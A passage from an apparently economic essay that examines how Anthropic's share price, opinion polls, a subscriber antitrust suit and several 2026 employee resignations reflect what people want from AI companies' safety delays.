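AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the market's. α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. If α is zero and β is 1, Anthropic's abnormal return was 15.9 − 1.5 = 14.4 percentage points. If β is 2 instead, it was about 13 percentage points.

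Researchers usually estimate α and β from a hundred or more earlier trading days, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six. They closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Within a week they had twice closed below the $83 offer price, before recovering to $91.88 on 27 November (东方财富网, *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价*, 2026). Some prices in the table are calculated from reported percentage changes.

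| Date | Closing price | Change from the previous trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | About $89 | −8% |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11% |
| 30 November (delay announced) | $106.45 | +16% |
| 1 December | About $111 | +4% |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +1% |
| 3 December | About $120 | +7% |

If the standard deviation of Anthropic's abnormal returns is eight percentage points, which is plausible given these swings, an abnormal return of 14.4 points is 1.8 standard deviations, just short of the two that researchers usually look for. The 7% rise at the opening is less than one standard deviation. For an established company with a standard deviation of two points, an abnormal return of 14.4 points would be overwhelming evidence that something had happened, but it wouldn't show what had happened.

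The direct cost of the delay is also far too small to detect in the share price. In the earlier example, delaying a release by six weeks cost Anthropic about $780 million in revenue. The company was worth about $1.2 trillion before the announcement, so even if all that revenue had been profit, the loss would have been about six cents a share. Shareholders could therefore have disliked the delay while the price rose by $14.57 for other reasons.

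### Other explanations for the rise

Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. More than three hours before the US market opened, *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German article for investors, had linked the shares to a cryptic post by one of the company's security engineers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise to this speculation and to a same-day Reuters report that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption.

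Other companies' share prices support this explanation. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell internet security, rose 11.0% and 10.2% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St. A delay in training Claude would not obviously help them, but customers worried about encryption might buy more from them.

There were also rumours, reported in 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), that Anthropic's run-rate revenue for November had beaten expectations. The same article cites a forecast by the analyst Jeff Pu that run-rate revenue would grow by about 10% from $81 billion at the end of October. 김's *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등* (2026) instead credits the safety strategy and concludes that investors now judge AI companies on trustworthiness as well as performance. The closing price is consistent with all three accounts.

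In his essay, Amodei also called for laws that would require outside testing and block models whose safety hadn't kept pace with their abilities, according to the Associated Press. Such laws would bind Anthropic's rivals too, and a company loses much less by waiting when its competitors also have to wait. Investors might have welcomed these proposals while disliking the voluntary delay, or they might have expected Congress to ignore the proposals.

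Some of the news was also old, and an event study can measure only the effect of news that surprises investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on the first day of trading that Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. If this was the same delay, Anthropic disclosed it before the sale, and investors who had read the prospectus had already taken it into account.

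The shares did not fall back over the next three days, so investors hadn't simply misread the announcement in the first hours. But more news about encryption came on 2 December, when Anthropic and several other large technology companies called for a faster move to new standards. The next day Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were up about 17% at midday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), and Anthropic rose with them again.

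With a standard deviation of eight points, it would take about 250 similar announcements to distinguish an average effect of one percentage point from chance, compared with about 16 if the standard deviation were two points. Announcements by Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would therefore be easier to study, although AI is a smaller part of those businesses.

### What investors have punished elsewhere

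The nearest comparison at Alphabet is from February 2024, when Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had produced historically absurd ones. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake rather than to the feature's withdrawal. A year earlier, the shares had fallen by more than 7% in a day after an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot included a factual error. That fall suggests that investors can also punish a careless launch.

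AI spending has caused larger falls in share prices. Meta's shares lost about 11% in a day in October 2025 after it raised its spending plans, mainly for AI, and reported a large tax charge. Microsoft's shares lost about 10% in January 2026 after it reported record investment and slightly slower growth in its cloud business. Neither company had announced a delay or a new safeguard. Investors seem to have worried about whether the companies would earn back the money they spent.

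Investors had the same worry about Anthropic. When its shares fell on their second day of trading, they were asking whether AI spending would pay off quickly enough and whether Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the past year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). A company priced this highly has to grow for years to justify its price, so shareholders can accept a six-week delay much more easily than a sign that customers are leaving.

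Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, bought $90.8 million of shares during that fall. "We're climbing a wall of worry," she said (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). By 2 December, 14 of the 17 analysts covering the company recommended buying, and their average target price was about $131 (Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). Analysts' targets are estimates of what the shares will be worth, so they can't show whether shareholders would give up some of that value for safety.

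Index funds have to buy a company's shares once it joins their index, whether or not their managers approve of how it releases models. Reuters cites an estimate that these funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

Votes show more directly what shareholders want. In December 2023 about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft backed a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Two months later 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a trade union federation's proposal for a report on how the company uses AI. A large minority of shareholders wanted more information, even though both boards opposed the proposals. But a report costs a company very little, and supporting either proposal did not mean accepting a later release or lower profits. Hart and Zingales's idea of letting shareholders choose between money and less harm would require a vote on a proposal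 with a stated cost.

### What people tell pollsters

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 US adults. Of these, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted capabilities developed as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

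This is a better question than whether people want AI to be safe, because it mentions something they would have to give up. But "more slowly" is vague. Someone might accept a month's wait for a better chatbot but object to a five-year wait for a medicine AI helped discover. People's answers also depend on what they know about the rules. The pollsters asked adults in general, including people who never use AI and so may lose little from a delay.

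The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI in late 2024 and early 2025. Two thirds said they used it regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so some people must use it regularly without trusting it. That can be sensible. Someone who asks AI to redraft a letter doesn't need to trust it much, because they can check every sentence before sending it, but an answer about a drug dose is harder to check.

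Both surveys predate the agents and security incidents of 2026, so opinions may have changed. Before Anthropic's share sale, CNBC reported that the company's prospectus would describe public antipathy to AI and data centres as a key risk, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, Nolan reports. Protesters have strong views, so their number is a poor guide to what most users think.

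Pollsters learn more by offering people a choice than by asking how important reliability, privacy, price and new abilities are, because people can call all four very important. Suppose a company charges $20 a month and offers to delete users' conversations immediately for another $5. If 80% of subscribers call privacy very important but only 10% pay the extra, that doesn't show that the rest don't care about privacy, because they may value immediate deletion at less than $5. If they would pay $3 on average and it costs the company $1 per subscriber, giving it to everyone would be worth more than it costs.

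### Subscribers who sued over a slowdown

Some users have argued in court that AI companies' caution harms them. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the leaders of these competing companies had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

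The claim makes some economic sense. Companies can agree to hold back improvements while charging the same price, much as a cartel holds back supply. Suppose a new model would be worth an extra $5 a month to each of 100 million subscribers. If every developer released its next model six weeks late, subscribers would lose about $750 million in total, but only $7.50 each. Hardly anyone would sue alone over that amount, so any lawsuit would probably be a class action.

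A handful of plaintiffs can't show how common their view is, and lawyers can have a financial reason to bring a case that few subscribers would have thought of. The plaintiffs are also paying customers, and a free user or a hospital worried about hackers might weigh the same delay differently. Even a win for the subscribers wouldn't establish that slower development was bad for users, because the main legal question would be whether the companies had agreed to it. Competitors who each say publicly that the industry should slow down haven't necessarily made an agreement, though their statements can make one easier to reach.

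The suit does give companies a reason to be wary of coordinating delays. A developer can still delay its own model without breaking competition law, but it takes a greater legal risk if it first asks its rivals to wait too, even though a shared delay would harm its business least.

### Three resignations

Employees know more than investors or users about how a company makes decisions, and in 2026 several resigned and explained why in public.

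Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI in February when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral, since AI is expensive to run. She worried because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but thought advertising would give the company strong reasons to break them later.

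OpenAI has so far kept its main promises about advertising, but its move towards auctions and "native" advertisements is in the direction she feared.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. His account is close to the prediction of the racing models, in which each team takes more risk than it would like.

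A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, although he considered the risk from current models low. State of AI found no corporate response from Anthropic at that point. In an essay that month, Amodei defended a middle way between not building AI and building it too fast. At the stock market debut he promised, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure" (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)).

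David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. OpenAI had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives its reply some support. But holding back one model doesn't show that the company has a good process for judging the others, and Robinson was well placed to see that process because of his work on the safety reports.

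### Whom to believe

People who resign usually give up money, which makes their testimony more credible. Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year and left ten weeks before the share sale, so he presumably lost most of his shares or options. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, because warnings about AI had long helped Anthropic's image. State of AI replies convincingly that no bank about to sell a company's shares wants the company's head of alignment science to say that the company has no plan.

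But people who leave are not a random sample of staff. If 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees thought the company was reckless and one of them resigned each month, the public could read a new warning every month for more than four years, while the other 99% would seldom make the news. Former employees can also have personal grievances, and they lose access to evidence that might change their minds. Their claims about specific events deserve more weight than their general judgments because others can check those claims.

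Staff who stay know more about current work but have more to lose. NPR reports an estimate that Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, though a few people will hold far more than most. An employee with the average holding would lose $440,000 if the share price fell by 1%. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but restrictions on many of the other shares last for 180 days, so most staff can't protect themselves from a fall in the price by selling everything.

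This makes Hubinger's statement unusually strong evidence of what he believes, since he had no obvious financial reason to make it and kept working for the company afterwards. It is much weaker evidence of the chance of extinction, which nobody can reliably measure. Praise from an employee with shares worth millions may be just as sincere, but such an employee would be expected to praise the company even without meaning it.

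Executives' statements are the most closely tied to the companies' interests. Altman told the *New York Times*' DealBook conference that rivalry between developers was "a bad thing" and called for more caution. He may well mean it, but saying so also suits a company that faces lawsuits and is behind on its listing. Legal liability makes a prospectus more reliable than a speech. Anthropic's prospectus warned that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", although State of AI had expected it to describe catastrophe mainly as a matter of regulation and reputation. But companies have a reason to list every danger they can think of, because an investor who was warned will find it harder to sue.

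An anonymous survey of all employees by an outside organisation would be more informative than any of these statements. The organisation could ask staff whether they had seen a safety concern overruled for commercial reasons, and how many months of delay they would accept if the delay lowered the value of their shares by a stated amount.

### What people say and what they do

Investors, users and staff all include people who say they want more caution. Yet investors bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation of 40 times its sales, more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and most employees stay in their jobs. Acting alone may achieve little, so this doesn't make them all hypocrites. Companies face a larger version of the same problem when they consider waiting alone. A user who supports rules to slow every developer gains almost nothing by cancelling one subscription. A researcher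 who resigns may think that someone less careful will take the job. Shareholders can sell, but someone else will own the shares.

Their wishes differ more clearly over money. Users want lower prices and higher limits, while investors need the company to earn far more than it does now. Investors gain the income from advertisements, and many free users accept them in exchange for more messages, but an employee resigned over them. Staff are unusual because many use the models all day, worry about what the next ones will do, and own enough shares to become rich if those models sell well.

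People's behaviour is also harder to interpret when they don't know what they are choosing, as in the sycophancy and ebook experiments. Investors can misjudge a company too, but they get audited accounts and can sue over false ones. Users get a free trial, and few would know if the company had cut short the model's safety tests.
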